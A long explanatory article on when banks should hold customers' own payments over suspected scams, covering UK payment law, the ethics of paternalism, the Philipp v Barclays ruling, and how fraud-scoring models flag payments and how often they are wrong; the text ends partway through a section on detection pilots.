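# When AI systems at banks should delay a customer's own payment

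## What a payment hold is and when a payment counts as voluntary

A payment hold is a temporary stop that a bank, broker or payment firm places on a payment its customer has ordered. The hold ends when the firm releases or refuses the payment, or the customer cancels it. Banks have long stopped payments that a thief seemed to have ordered. More recently, they have begun to stop payments that the customer ordered and, when asked, still wants to make. The usual reason is the authorised push payment (APP) scam, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending the money themselves.

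In an ordinary case, a customer uses a banking app to send £12,000 to an account they have never paid before. The bank's software gives the payment a high score for signs of fraud, so the bank holds it and a member of staff calls the customer. The customer says the money is for a second-hand camper van and asks the bank to send it now, because the seller has another buyer coming at six that evening.

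A customer buying a camper van from a fake seller would answer questions about the payment much as a customer with a real seller would, in the same tone and without lying.

### How the money moves

A bank transfer is mostly an exchange of messages. *How do bank payments work* (2016), by the British app-based bank Monzo, uses the example of sending £50 to a friend. The friend's bank credits the friend's account and sends back an acknowledgement, and the payer's bank then debits the payer. The banks move the money between themselves later, normally three times each banking day, through accounts at the Bank of England, according to *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026), a guide from Pay.UK, which runs Britain's instant transfer network.

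In Faster Payments, the sending bank must report a payment's outcome within 15 seconds, and nobody can cancel or recall the payment once the bank has submitted it to the central system. If the receiving bank accepts the money and then discovers a fraud, it can return it as a new payment. Pay.UK's page *How Faster Payments work* also mentions an industry procedure for recovering payments that customers sent by mistake. Neither route helps much once a scammer has emptied the account.

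A transfer can be reliably stopped only before the sending bank submits it. Under Pay.UK's guide, a small percentage of payments may wait while a bank investigates, and the sending bank must tell the customer that the payment has not yet gone. The guide does not require banks to run fraud checks, leaving that to each bank's policy.

A hold also gives the customer time to ask the bank to cancel the payment. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, the main British law on payments, a customer generally cannot revoke an order once the bank has received it, unless the bank agrees. The Regulations originally required the bank to get the money to the payee's bank by the end of the next business day, but ministers have since relaxed that deadline for suspected fraud.

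### Authorised and unauthorised payments

The law classifies payments by who consented to them, and the reasons for consenting matter little. Under the Regulations, a payer authorises a payment by consenting to it in the form agreed with the bank, which online usually means logging in and confirming. If the payer did not consent, the payment is unauthorised, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. The customer may have to cover up to £35 if a thief used a lost or stolen card, and the whole loss if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that its systems authenticated it, and a record that somebody used the card or log-in does not necessarily prove consent.

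Payments made in APP scams count as authorised because the fraudster tricks the customer into making them. A payment is unauthorised if a fraudster takes the money without the customer knowing. The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's conduct regulator for financial firms, explains this distinction to consumers in *Fraudulent payments* (2016, updated May 2026) and says that different refund rules apply to each type.

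Under American rules, whether a scam payment counts as unauthorised can depend on who starts it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* describe a caller who poses as the bank, persuades a customer to reveal a texted code and uses it to send the money. That transfer is unauthorised because the caller started it. If the caller had instead persuaded the customer to send the money, the transfer would not count as unauthorised. The Bureau makes one exception, for transfers at a cash machine that someone forces the customer to make.

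British decisions on threats made from a distance have reached the opposite conclusion. The Financial Ombudsman Service, a free alternative to the courts for complaints about financial firms, considered a £500 payment by a Santander customer in *DRN-5976322* and concluded that blackmail or duress does not make a transaction unauthorised. It reached the same conclusion in *DRN-6040569*, about an HSBC customer who had paid a blackmailer by debit card, but added that a bank may sometimes need to make extra checks before paying. A payment can therefore be authorised in law even if it was not voluntary in any ordinary sense.

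Authorised fraud can also involve card payments. Which?'s *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund* reports that fraudsters increasingly persuade victims to approve these instead of transfers, and quotes an industry specialist who compares fraud to a balloon that bulges elsewhere when squeezed.

### Warn, delay, refuse, restrict

A bank with a suspicion can do four things, and each takes more out of the customer's hands than the one before.

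A bank's system can warn the customer, as British banks already do when a payer types in a name that does not match the one on the receiving account. The customer can still pay after reading the warning, and some plainly would. In *DRN-6234990*, a complaint against the bank TSB, the ombudsman Mark O'Connor was not persuaded that a warning would have stopped the customer from paying.

It can delay, which is the hold proper. The order stands, and the bank has said "not yet".

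A bank can refuse a payment order, but under the UK's Payment Services Regulations it must tell the customer, give its reasons where possible, and explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal. As made in 2017, the Regulations also bar a bank from refusing an authorised order when the customer has met every condition in the account contract, unless the payment would be unlawful. A bank's power to refuse therefore depends largely on the terms of that contract and on the strength of its underlying duty to pay, which was the issue in the British case Philipp v Barclays.

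Last, the bank can restrict the account. The contract may let it block a card or other means of payment on reasonable grounds, such as suspected fraudulent use. The bank must give its reasons before the block or, if it can't, immediately afterwards, and must lift the block as soon as practicable once those reasons no longer apply. This is the least targeted of the four options because it also stops payments that nobody suspects, such as rent.

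The categories in the list can overlap. For the camper van buyer, for example, a delay past six o'clock has the same effect as a refusal.

### How a willing payer's consent can be defective

People who insist on a payment may still not be choosing it freely. Three problems are common, and each looks different to the bank.

**Deception.** A caller claiming to be from the bank's fraud team tells a customer that thieves are inside their account and that they must move their savings to a "safe" one. The customer wants to keep the money but sends it to the scammer because of a false belief about who owns the receiving account. The customer uses their own phone and passes every security check, so only the payment itself looks unusual, perhaps because it is a large sum to a new payee. Correct information can in principle fix the false belief, provided the customer believes the bank rather than the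 caller.

A customer who is being threatened or controlled may know exactly what is happening. In *DRN-5147970*, a 2025 Financial Ombudsman Service decision, Miss M described a coercive relationship in which her partner forced her to send him money between June and November 2019. NatWest blocked one of the early payments, for £2,600, and contacted her. According to its notes, she confirmed that the payment was genuine, so the bank released it. The ombudsman accepted that she had been in a traumatic situation, but found that the Regulations take no account of duress and thought she would have confirmed any later payment too. NatWest had offered to refund half the disputed money, £13,421, and the ombudsman called that fair.

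Customers can also make payments under blackmail, sometimes several in quick succession. In *DRN-5689721*, a stranger threatened Mr S over an escort's bill he had never run up. Mr S opened an account with the payment firm Revolut and, on one evening in March 2025, made four payments to the same recipient in under an hour and a half, about £4,200 in all. The blackmailer coached him on what reasons to give. The ombudsman thought Revolut should arguably have made more checks, most likely at the fourth payment, but that Mr S would have given false answers and ignored any warning. Another victim, an HSBC customer in *DRN-4694055*, said he had deliberately failed to log in several times to alert the bank, but HSBC then saw a successful log-in and a payment to someone he had paid before.

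A warning is nearly useless in such cases because the customer already knows what is wrong. A delay might help if it gives them a chance to speak to someone alone. But it might also leave them having to explain to a violent partner why the money has not arrived.

**Impaired capacity.** A man with dementia pays a roofer, forgets, and pays him again in each of the next two weeks. There may be no fraud, only a roofer who doesn't question the extra payments. The bank sees a familiar payee and a correct password, though if someone calls the man, his answers may not quite make sense. Whether a hold helps depends on the impairment. Someone who is drunk, feverish or in a manic episode may think differently after a few days. A delay won't restore the judgment of someone with advanced dementia, so it helps only if the bank uses the time to find another person who can help.

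### Soft and hard paternalism

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines paternalism by three conditions: someone interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, does so without that person's consent, and does so only because they believe it will serve that person's good. A payment hold may not meet the last two. A customer who signed a contract permitting holds has, in a sense, consented in advance, and a bank that would have to refund the loss has its own financial reason to hold the payment. Dworkin raises the problem of mixed motives but doesn't resolve it.

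Dworkin's distinction between soft and hard paternalism matters more for banks. Soft paternalism permits interference only when it is needed to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably, while hard paternalism at least sometimes permits stopping a person even when they are.

The standard illustration comes from chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn them. Mill thinks a passer-by may seize them and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, since liberty is doing what one desires and the walker does not desire "to fall into the river". He adds, though retellings tend to omit it, that when harm is possible but not certain, the passer-by may warn the walker but not restrain them, because only the walker can judge whether the risk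 is worth taking. The exceptions are a child, someone delirious, and someone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents proper reflection.

In Dworkin's version, the walker speaks only Japanese, so nobody can explain the danger. The soft paternalist holds the walker back to find out whether they know about it. If they know and still want to cross, the soft paternalist must let them.

The two versions give a bank different answers. A bank almost never knows that a payment is a scam in the way one can know that a bridge is down. It has a risk score, which estimates the odds. Under Mill's wording, odds would justify only a warning, unless the customer came under one of the exceptions. A fair number of scam victims probably do, because someone who believes their savings will vanish by five o'clock is clearly in what Mill called a state of excitement.

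Joel Feinberg, the American philosopher who did most to develop the soft position, offers a test that a bank can use in the remaining cases. In his essay "Legal Paternalism", quoted in Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), he concludes that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when a temporary intervention is necessary to establish whether it is. He later reworked the essay for *Harm to Self* (1986), the third volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. Serious doubt about whether the conduct is voluntary is enough to justify a temporary intervention while someone finds out. But the doctrine also limits intervention. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* summarises it as holding that a harm someone voluntarily accepts is never a good reason for a criminal ban on what they do. Feinberg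 was writing about criminal law, but his reasoning applies easily enough to institutions such as banks.

Sources use the term "weak paternalism" differently. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, a chapter on Mill, uses "weak" for roughly what Dworkin calls "soft". Dworkin uses "weak" for interfering with people's means when those means are likely to defeat their own ends. His definition fits the customer moving savings to a "safe" account fairly well.

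### Why a short delay fits, and where it stops fitting

A short hold is close to a textbook case of soft paternalism. It delays the payment but leaves the decision to the customer, and it gives the bank time to find out whether the customer knows where the money is going. If nobody contacts the customer during the hold, it only delays the payment.

Mill's discussion of poison sales is a useful guide to how to question a customer. He would let the law require a seller to record the buyer's name, ask what the poison is for, write down the answer, and sometimes have a third person present. He would not require a doctor's certificate in every case, because that would make a legitimate purchase "sometimes impossible, always expensive". His concern was murder, so the parallel with payment holds is loose, but the passage gives a fair idea of how much inconvenience he thought a free adult could put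 up with.

The justification for a hold ends once the bank has established whether the payment is voluntary. If the bank has explained the suspected scam, and the customer has understood, checked, and still wants to pay, holding the payment again on the same evidence is hard paternalism because it overrides a voluntary choice. A second hold needs new evidence, such as a fresh report about the receiving account.

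The difficult case is the customer who has heard the warning and does not believe it. Scammers work hard to produce this disbelief, for instance by telling victims that the bank's own staff are in on the theft. Dworkin's example of a man who jumps from a window expecting to float down suggests that such a customer has not chosen knowingly and may be restrained, because his mistake is about a fact. But the man is certainly wrong about gravity, while the bank only suspects fraud. If disagreeing with the bank were itself proof of defective consent, no customer could ever get a held payment released by argument, and the soft position would in effect become the hard one. A fixed end date for the hold is a crude answer, but it stops the bank from judging its own suspicion indefinitely.

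Some philosophers instead accept a degree of hard paternalism. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope cites the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who hold that concern for people's good sometimes justifies restricting even autonomous actions. But he notes that they defend only individual acts of this kind, not policies. Their defense therefore doesn't cover a bank that applies a rule for stopping payments to all its customers.

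### Objections

Unlike a passer-by who stops a walker at a bridge, a bank has a contract with the person it stops and may gain from stopping them. It holds the customer's money on terms that oblige it to pay, and a Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman decision calls making the payments customers ask for the bank's principal duty. The decision also cites the bank's regulatory obligation to have systems against fraud. The bank has other grounds to intervene, because it can see things about the receiving account that the customer cannot, and it is often the last party able to stop the money. The worry about its motive is harder to answer, because a bank that bears the cost of scams but not of needless delays will hold too many payments and describe this as care. That is a reason for outside rules on when it may hold a payment and for how long.

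A delay can itself do harm. A customer may lose a van to another buyer, a house purchase may fall through, or a builder's wages may arrive late. Britain partly recognises this harm. Amending text reproduced by Better Regulation makes a bank that uses the new delay power liable for resulting charges and interest, though a lost sale is neither. The usual argument for delay is that wrongly holding a payment is less serious than wrongly sending one, because a bank can release a held payment but can rarely recover money sent to a criminal. That is true of any single payment, but it does not settle how many genuine customers a bank may inconvenience to catch one scam, which depends on how often the software is wrong.

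Age is a poor indicator of incapacity. Some hold laws, particularly American ones, single out older customers, most of whom are as able to choose as anyone else. The blackmailer who found Mr S was not relying on dementia. Dworkin reads Mill as putting the burden of proof on whoever interferes with an adult of sound mind and reversing it for a child, so a rule based on age moves a competent 70-year-old some way towards being treated as a child. Defenders can reply that age only gives the bank a reason to check and does not prove incapacity. That argument is fair for a five-minute phone call but much weaker for a hold of several weeks, which ought to require some evidence about this customer and this payment.

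## Philipp v Barclays: the bank's duty to carry out the order

The leading English case on whether a bank must stop a customer from paying a fraudster is the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). Five judges agreed that Barclays owed no such duty to Fiona Philipp, a music teacher who lost £700,000 in an APP scam. Barclays had asked the courts to dismiss her claim without a trial, so the judges heard no witnesses, and what staff said to her at the counter is still in dispute.

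### How the couple came to send the money

The fraud began with what seems to have been a genuine warning. In late February 2018 a member of HSBC's fraud team rang Mrs Philipp's husband Robin, a retired physician, about a suspicious payment of around £10,000. When he rang back, someone redirected him to a man who called himself Jonathan Watts and claimed to work for the Financial Conduct Authority alongside the National Crime Agency. The most detailed account is Judge Russen's in the High Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2021), which draws on notes the couple later gave the police.

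Watts said he was investigating staff at HSBC, including the person who had first called, and at Tilney, the firm that held Dr Philipp's investments. He said the couple should move their savings to "safe accounts" until the arrests. When Dr Philipp hesitated, Watts had him look up the National Crime Agency's number on its website, and Dr Philipp then received a call showing that number.

On 5 March Dr Philipp arranged to move £950,000 from Tilney to his wife's Barclays account, telling his adviser that he and his wife had a chance to buy a bigger house. Earlier that day Detective Constable Mandy Claridge had visited the couple at home and told them she believed they were victims of a fraud. Watts had phoned minutes before to predict the visit, and he stayed on the line to listen. They told DC Claridge they did not want to discuss it. Another man then phoned, with her number showing on the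 screen, and said the National Crime Agency was a higher authority than the police.

On 10 March the couple went to a Barclays branch in Bristol, where Mrs Philipp ordered a payment of £400,000 to Lambi Petroleum, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Dr Philipp falsely volunteered that he had dealt with the company before. Three days later, at another branch, she ordered a payment of £300,000 to Bonito Systems, also in the Emirates, while Watts listened through an open phone line. Before sending each payment, the bank telephoned Mrs Philipp, who confirmed that she had ordered it and wanted to go ahead.

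For payments over £10,000, Barclays had a script in which staff asked what the payment was for and whether anyone had told the customer to make it, and warned that no bank or police force would ask for money to go to a "safe account". Mrs Philipp says nobody asked her any safeguarding questions. One employee told the bank she was "100% confident" that she had asked about the purpose, and said she had raised scams too. The other remembered asking whether the payment was genuine. If either employee did read out the script, the couple paid even though it described their situation almost exactly.

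DC Claridge came back on 15 March and the couple turned her away. The next day the police told Barclays that fraudsters in the Emirates had compromised the account, and the bank froze it. On 19 March Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000 to Bonito. When the branch refused, the couple rang the bank's fraud department and falsely claimed that they would lose a contract unless the money went that day. Two old friends of Dr Philipp became so worried that they went to HSBC and Tilney. The couple accepted that Watts was a fraud only after DC Claridge's third visit, on 26 March. The £700,000 was most of their life savings.

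They went ahead because they thought they were protecting their money and helping to catch criminals, and because Watts had discredited in advance almost everyone who might contradict him. Dr Philipp told the police that he felt caught in a vice, "not knowing who to trust".

### The Quincecare duty

Mrs Philipp's lawyers relied on a duty named after *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, a 1988 case. Barclays had lent a company money to buy four chemist shops, and the company's chairman, who had authority to give payment orders, diverted the money for himself. Mr Justice Steyn held that a bank must not carry out an order while it has reasonable grounds, even without proof, for believing the order is an attempt to misappropriate the company's funds. He found that Barclays had no such grounds, so it was not at fault.

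The duty first cost a bank heavily in *Singularis v Daiwa*. The investment bank Daiwa had paid out a company's money on the orders of the company's sole shareholder, despite obvious signs that he was defrauding it. The courts held Daiwa liable, with a 25 per cent reduction for the company's own negligence. In the Supreme Court in 2019, Lady Hale said Daiwa should have suspended payment until it had made reasonable inquiries. Judges had created this obligation to hold a payment without legislation.

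In all these cases, however, someone acting for the customer gave the order, whereas Mrs Philipp gave the orders herself. Judge Russen found this decisive, since Mrs Philipp "could not steal from herself", and he dismissed the claim in January 2021.

### The Court of Appeal's extension

The Court of Appeal's *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2022) revived Mrs Philipp's claim. Lord Justice Birss agreed that the earlier cases all involved dishonest agents but thought their reasoning did not depend on that fact. He reasoned that a bank making a payment acts as its customer's agent, so it would obviously be liable if it paid knowing that the order was part of a scheme to take the customer's money. Where the bank knew less than that, *Quincecare* required it to stop and ask if an ordinary prudent banker would. On this view, the duty applied whether the thief was a company's chairman or a stranger on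 the phone.

Barclays had to dispute the middle step, so it argued that even if a bank actually knew its customer was the unwitting victim of a scam, its only duty to her would be to pay. It added that in practice the bank's regulatory and anti-money-laundering obligations would stop the payment. Birss thought it at least arguable that a bank that knew and still paid would be liable to the customer.

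He also refused to accept, without a trial, that the duty was unworkable. A voluntary code from 2017 already advised banks on spotting payments like these, and Mrs Philipp's expert, Nigel Brigden, said that prudent banks had systems to do this. The Court of Appeal decided only that a duty to a deceived customer was possible in principle and that a trial should settle whether one arose here, and it did not find Barclays at fault.

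### Why the Supreme Court reversed it

Lord Leggatt, writing for all five judges in July 2023, started from the contract. Money in a current account is a debt the bank owes the customer, and the bank has agreed to pay it out as the customer directs. Unless the two have agreed otherwise, that duty is strict, and the bank must carry out a clear order promptly whether or not it thinks the payment is wise.

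Banks also owe a duty of reasonable care, which the Court of Appeal had thought could justify a pause. Lord Leggatt answered that care governs how a bank carries out an order and cannot be a reason for not carrying it out. The duty of care applies where the order leaves something open. In one old case, a customer's telegram told his bank to stop a cheque but gave the wrong cheque number, and the Court of Appeal at the time thought the bank should have checked what he meant. A clear order to send £400,000 to a named account leaves nothing to interpret. The duty of care therefore never conflicts with the duty to carry out the order, and *Quincecare* was wrong to try to balance them.

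He thought it had also erred by balancing them on policy grounds. A court that reads an unwritten term into a contract is looking for what the parties must have intended. It is for legislators to decide how much friction in banking is justified to prevent fraud.

That left the *Quincecare* result needing a new justification, and the UK Supreme Court found one in the law of agency. An agent has no authority to steal from the person they act for. A dishonest director's order is therefore not really the company's order, and a bank that has reason to suspect dishonesty must check before carrying it out. The same principle protects an individual whose attorney or joint account holder is stealing from them.

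None of this applies to a customer who gives the order in person. Mrs Philipp's lawyers argued that she had not "really" intended to pay criminals. Lord Leggatt replied that an intention based on a false belief is still an intention. By that reasoning, Mill's traveller intends to cross the bridge even though he doesn't know it is unsafe. Lord Leggatt also said that the law gives the deceived person remedies against the deceiver, not against an innocent bank.

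Lord Leggatt left open one possible exception. An Australian judge had suggested in 1978 that a bank should not carry out an order if it knows something that the customer does not know and that would plainly change the customer's mind. Without deciding whether that test was right, Lord Leggatt said that if the police told a bank that fraud lay behind a payment, and the customer did not know this, it might be right to alert the customer first and ask whether to proceed. This did not help Mrs Philipp, because she already knew about the size of the payments, their destination and the unfamiliar payees, and the police tip-off reached Barclays after both payments had gone.

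### What the ruling means for a hold

A bank that delays a clear order from its own customer, with no statute or contract term to permit the delay, risks breaching its duty even if its suspicion is reasonable. Reasonable suspicion is about the most that a bank's fraud software can provide. Lord Leggatt drew on a New Zealand case in which Westpac refused a payment because it reasonably believed that making it would assist a breach of trust. Westpac had no defence because it could not show any actual wrongdoing.

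If a bank wrongly delays a payment that turns out to be a scam, being right about the scam does not by itself excuse the breach, but the customer usually has little to sue for because they still have the money. A customer whose payment was genuine has a stronger claim. If the bank had no right to hold the camper van buyer's £12,000 past six o'clock, he could try to recover what losing the van cost him. *Paget's Law of Banking*, a leading textbook, says that a bank is liable for the consequences of a late payment only if it was negligent. Barclays told the Court of Appeal that this was wrong, and the strict duty the Supreme Court later described is hard to reconcile with the textbook's view.

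The law still gives banks a few grounds for stopping a payment. A bank may refuse an order if paying would make it commit a money-laundering offence, but this seldom covers scam payments, because a victim's savings are usually not criminal property until the fraudster receives them. If a bank has reasonable grounds to think a customer lacks the mental capacity to manage their account, its duty of care may require it to make inquiries before paying. The man with dementia who keeps paying the roofer may therefore have more protection in common law than Mrs Philipp, who had capacity but was deceived. Britain has since given banks a limited statutory power to delay suspicious payments.

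### What account terms can change

The rules above are defaults, which banks can change in their own terms. Under Barclays's January 2018 terms, the bank did not have to follow an instruction if it reasonably thought the payment was connected to fraud, including where someone was obtaining the money "through deception". That clause let Barclays refuse the third payment on 19 March. Lord Leggatt observed that without it, Mrs Philipp could potentially have sued if the refusal had caused her loss.

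The clause gave Barclays the right to stop a suspicious payment but no duty to do so, and the same terms warned customers that the bank was unlikely to refund money they had been persuaded to pay. A bank with terms like these can defend a hold by showing that its suspicion was reasonable, and the contract gives the customer no claim if the bank never held the payment. Any pressure to use this power has to come from outside the contract, such as from a rule requiring refunds.

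The UK Supreme Court said that a bank could expressly agree not to carry out an order when it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has tricked the customer into it. Few banks have an obvious reason to offer that term. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, so a consumer could challenge a clause that let a bank hold any payment for as long as it liked.

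### The claim for failing to get the money back

Mrs Philipp could still pursue her claim that Barclays took too long to try to recall the payments. She told the bank about the fraud on 27 March 2018, but it did not try to recall them until 31 May, and its attempts failed.

Lord Leggatt held that before 27 March the bank had no authority to reverse payments its customer still wanted. Once she had reported the fraud, it was arguable that staff should have asked whether she wanted them to try to reverse them, and she would surely have said yes. This is consistent with the rest of the judgment, because the bank would have been carrying out her wishes. He thought the chance of recovering anything looked slim, but that the facts needed investigating. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), the court also left the question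 of whether the duty exists at all for a fuller hearing.

Other victims soon tried to widen the claim. CCP Graduate School, which had lost money through payments from its NatWest account to an account at Santander, sued both banks. LexisNexis' *APP fraud* (2024) reports that in 2024 the High Court barred the *Quincecare* claim against NatWest but let the school continue its claim that Santander should have tried to retrieve the money. That claim would have extended the duty considerably, because the school was not Santander's customer.

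On 25 March 2025, Mrs Justice Eady allowed Santander's appeal in the High Court case *Santander UK Plc v CCP Graduate School Limited* (2025). As Penningtons Manches Cooper's *High Court on appeal rejects novel 'retrieval duty' on a recipient bank* explains, a bank does not owe people it has no contract with a duty to undo payments its own customers have properly ordered. According to Freshfields' *Retrieval duty rejected* (2025), the judge also called the claim fanciful on its facts because the money had already left the Santander account.

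A victim may still have a claim against their own bank. Mondaq's *High Court finds retrieval duty arguable against sending bank* describes a later ruling, from 2025, that let such a claim proceed because a bank's duty of care to its customer may include asking for instructions to recover the money once it hears of the fraud. The court only had to find the claim arguable, which is a low bar, and none of these rulings ordered a bank to pay.

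### The ruling tested against the facts

The most practical argument for the decision is that it gives banks certainty. Judge Russen asked how large a payment would have to be before a bank must question it, and whether an overseas payment or a new payee was suspicious in itself. No agreed code settled these questions in March 2018. But Barclays had set £10,000 as the point at which its staff should read out the scam script, and a court could have held the bank to that threshold. The judge also raised the objection that banks often choose to do more than the law requires, and turning their procedures into legal duties would penalise the careful ones.

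Guildhall Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank plc [2023] UKSC 25* (2023) doubts that the decision will bring certainty, pointing to the passage about information the bank has and the customer lacks. Lord Leggatt gives the police as an example of a source of such information. Nobody yet knows whether several earlier fraud reports about the receiving account, or a high risk score, would also count.

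The argument from autonomy is that Mrs Philipp was entitled to decide what to do with her own money. She insisted on the payments, but by Feinberg's test her choice was not very voluntary, because she was wrong about who owned the accounts she was paying into. The Supreme Court was deciding what a bank must do under an ordinary contract, not whether her choice met that test. Its reasoning does not make a temporary hold wrong where the customer has agreed to one or Parliament has allowed it.

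The court made a strong case for leaving Parliament to decide who should bear the losses. A judge can only make one bank pay one customer, while Parliament can consult, set limits and divide the cost between the sending and receiving banks. Two weeks before the judgment, Parliament had passed an Act requiring a refund scheme. The scheme did not help Mrs Philipp, and it would not have covered her transfers to the Emirates even if it had existed in 2018, because it applied only to payments made through Faster Payments.

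One argument against the ruling is that a bank sees patterns its customers cannot. Until March 2018, Mrs Philipp's account had shown a music teacher's modest income and spending. It then received £950,000, and she sent most of it to two new overseas payees within five days. Lord Leggatt replied that she knew all this. She did know each fact, but a bank that has dealt with hundreds of scams is far better placed to recognise what the facts mean together than someone living through her first.

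The Philipps are an awkward example for this argument, though, because five days before the first order a detective had told them in their own home what the pattern meant. Better questions at the counter might still have changed their minds, and Judge Russen thought ruling that out without a trial would take too much conjecture. But the Philipps lied to HSBC, Tilney and Barclays, often with Watts listening, so it seems doubtful that better questions would have worked.

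A short hold would probably have failed as well. Mrs Philipp gave her first order on 10 March and believed Watts until 26 March, sixteen days later, and in that time she kept pressing the bank to send more. Barclays saved the last £250,000 by imposing a block with no fixed end after the police rang, and the block was still in place when DC Claridge finally convinced the Philipps that Watts was deceiving them.

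## How a model picks payments to stop, and how often it is wrong

In 2018 Barclays expected branch staff to read a script about scams to customers sending more than £10,000. Few scam payments are now made in a branch. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, British victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams made 519,433 payments in 2025, of which 5,289 went through a branch and 410,417 through mobile banking. Banks can't question everyone who pays from a phone, so they use software to give each payment a risk score, and then they look more closely at the payments with the highest scores.

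### From the order to the hold

When the camper van buyer orders his £12,000 payment, the bank's software compares the amount with what he usually sends. It also checks whether he has paid this account before, whether he is using his usual phone, and how he is handling it. A customer who normally pays within seconds but now lingers on every screen may be following someone's instructions. Some software can detect that another person is controlling the device remotely. Through a scheme called Scams Signal, mobile networks also send banks real-time information, such as whether the customer is on a call.

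The receiving account often gives the best clue, but if it is at another bank, the sending bank can't see its history. Criminals move stolen money through chains of "mule" accounts, whose owners lend or sell the use of them. Mastercard has traced these chains with British banks for years. Its scoring service, Consumer Fraud Risk, combines the tracing with account names, payment values, the payer's and payee's histories, and the payee's links to accounts associated with scams.

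A bank or its supplier trains the model on past payments, each labelled as fraudulent or genuine according to what customers later reported. One common method, XGBoost, builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. Training estimates how much each combination of facts about a payment raises the odds of fraud, so nobody has to write a rule such as "stop anything over £10,000 to a new payee".

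The labels are imperfect. People can take years to realise that an investment or a romance was a scam, so last year's data contains scam payments still labelled genuine. Also, if the bank holds a payment and the customer gives up on it, nobody may ever find out whether it was a scam.

The finished model scores each new payment. A service that Visa sells to banks gives a score from 1 to 99, with codes for the main reasons behind it. A score of 80 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of fraud. To find the probability, a bank has to check what share of past payments that scored 80 proved to be scams, which might be one in twenty.

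The bank then sets score thresholds, so a payment above one score might trigger a warning and a payment above a higher score might trigger a hold. Some firms also use blunter rules, such as a cap on payments to cryptocurrency companies, and Singapore uses a fixed trigger for some holds.

After a bank holds a payment, staff usually review the reasons and contact the customer. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), written for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, describes one firm that combines the output of 33 AI models to pick out payments for staff to discuss with customers. Other firms have set up specialist teams to talk customers out of a scam, which interviewees called "breaking the spell". In *DRN 5849948*, a complaint about NatWest, the Financial Ombudsman Service said that once a bank has flagged a payment, it should typically make further checks.

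### Why a coached customer is harder to detect than a thief

A thief who has taken over an account behaves differently from its owner. The thief may log in from a new phone, type at a different speed and empty the account in minutes. If the bank is unsure, it can ring the customer, who will say at once that the payment isn't theirs.

A scammer who coaches a customer also prepares them for the bank's call, as Mrs Philipp's two confirmations showed. The software can use only the payment itself, the receiving account and perhaps the fact that a call is in progress.

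Britain's figures reflect the difference only roughly. UK Finance reports that banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take through unauthorised fraud in 2025, but gives no matching figure for APP scams. Visa (2024) reports, in a case study promoting its scoring service, that banks identify 25% of APP scam cases. That figure comes from Visa's own 2022 research and measures cases rather than money, so it isn't directly comparable with UK Finance's.

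The scams that are growing also leave the fewest traces. UK Finance separates scams in which victims think they are paying someone else, such as their solicitor or their own bank, from those in which they pay the person they meant to pay, who then cheats them. A name check can catch some of the first kind, but it can't catch a fake investment firm whose account carries the firm's name. Losses to dishonest payees rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million, while losses from misdirected payments fell to just under a quarter of all authorised push payment (APP) losses.

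Purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive, made up 71% of APP cases in 2025 and cost £671 on average. Payments of that size look like ordinary shopping. Investment scams often begin with small payments, which make the later, larger ones look less unusual. Victims of romance scams made 9.7 payments each on average, and after the first, the scammer may no longer be a new payee.

Coercion leaves even less evidence for a model to detect. A controlling partner's account may have received ordinary payments from the victim for years, and it probably has no fraud reports against it.

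### Nineteen genuine payments for every scam

Most of the payments that even a good model stops will be genuine, because scams are so rare. Faster Payments carried 5.548 billion payments in 2025, according to Pay.UK's *Annual summary of payment statistics 2025* (2026). UK Finance counted 486,050 scam payments among them, or about 1 in 11,400.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model catches 60% of scam payments and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine ones. One in every 11,400 payments is a scam, so for each scam the model has a 60% chance of catching, it also flags about 11 genuine payments. Dividing 11.4 by 0.6 gives 19 genuine payments stopped for each scam caught. At these rates, the model would have stopped about 5.5 million genuine payments and 292,000 scams in 2025. About 95% of the payments it flags are genuine, even though it correctly clears 99.9% of genuine payments.

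The base rate is uncertain. Some victims never report a scam, so the true rate is higher. Pay.UK's total also includes standing orders and returned payments, which scammers seldom use. Among single immediate payments alone, the rate would be about 1 in 9,700, and the model would stop 16 genuine payments per scam.

Reducing wrong flags helps more than catching more scams. If the model caught 90% of scams, it would still stop 13 genuine payments for each scam it caught. If it still caught 60% but wrongly flagged 0.05% of genuine payments, it would stop between nine and ten genuine payments per scam caught. Scoring only payments to new payees wouldn't help much by itself, because both scams and wrongly flagged genuine payments are more common among them.

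"False positive rate" can mean the share of genuine payments that a model flags, which is 0.1% here, or the share of flagged payments that are genuine, which is 95%. Suppliers and researchers use the phrase in both ways, sometimes without saying which they mean.

### What detection systems have achieved

The best-known British test took place in 2023, when Pay.UK gave past Faster Payments data from a group of banks to the card network Visa and the fraud specialists Synectics Solutions and Featurespace. Each company built its own model over three months. The announcement, *Pay.UK's Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations, Detecting Over £112m Worth of Fraud*, reports an average "40% uplift in fraud detection at a 5:1 false positive rate", worth more than £112 million a year.

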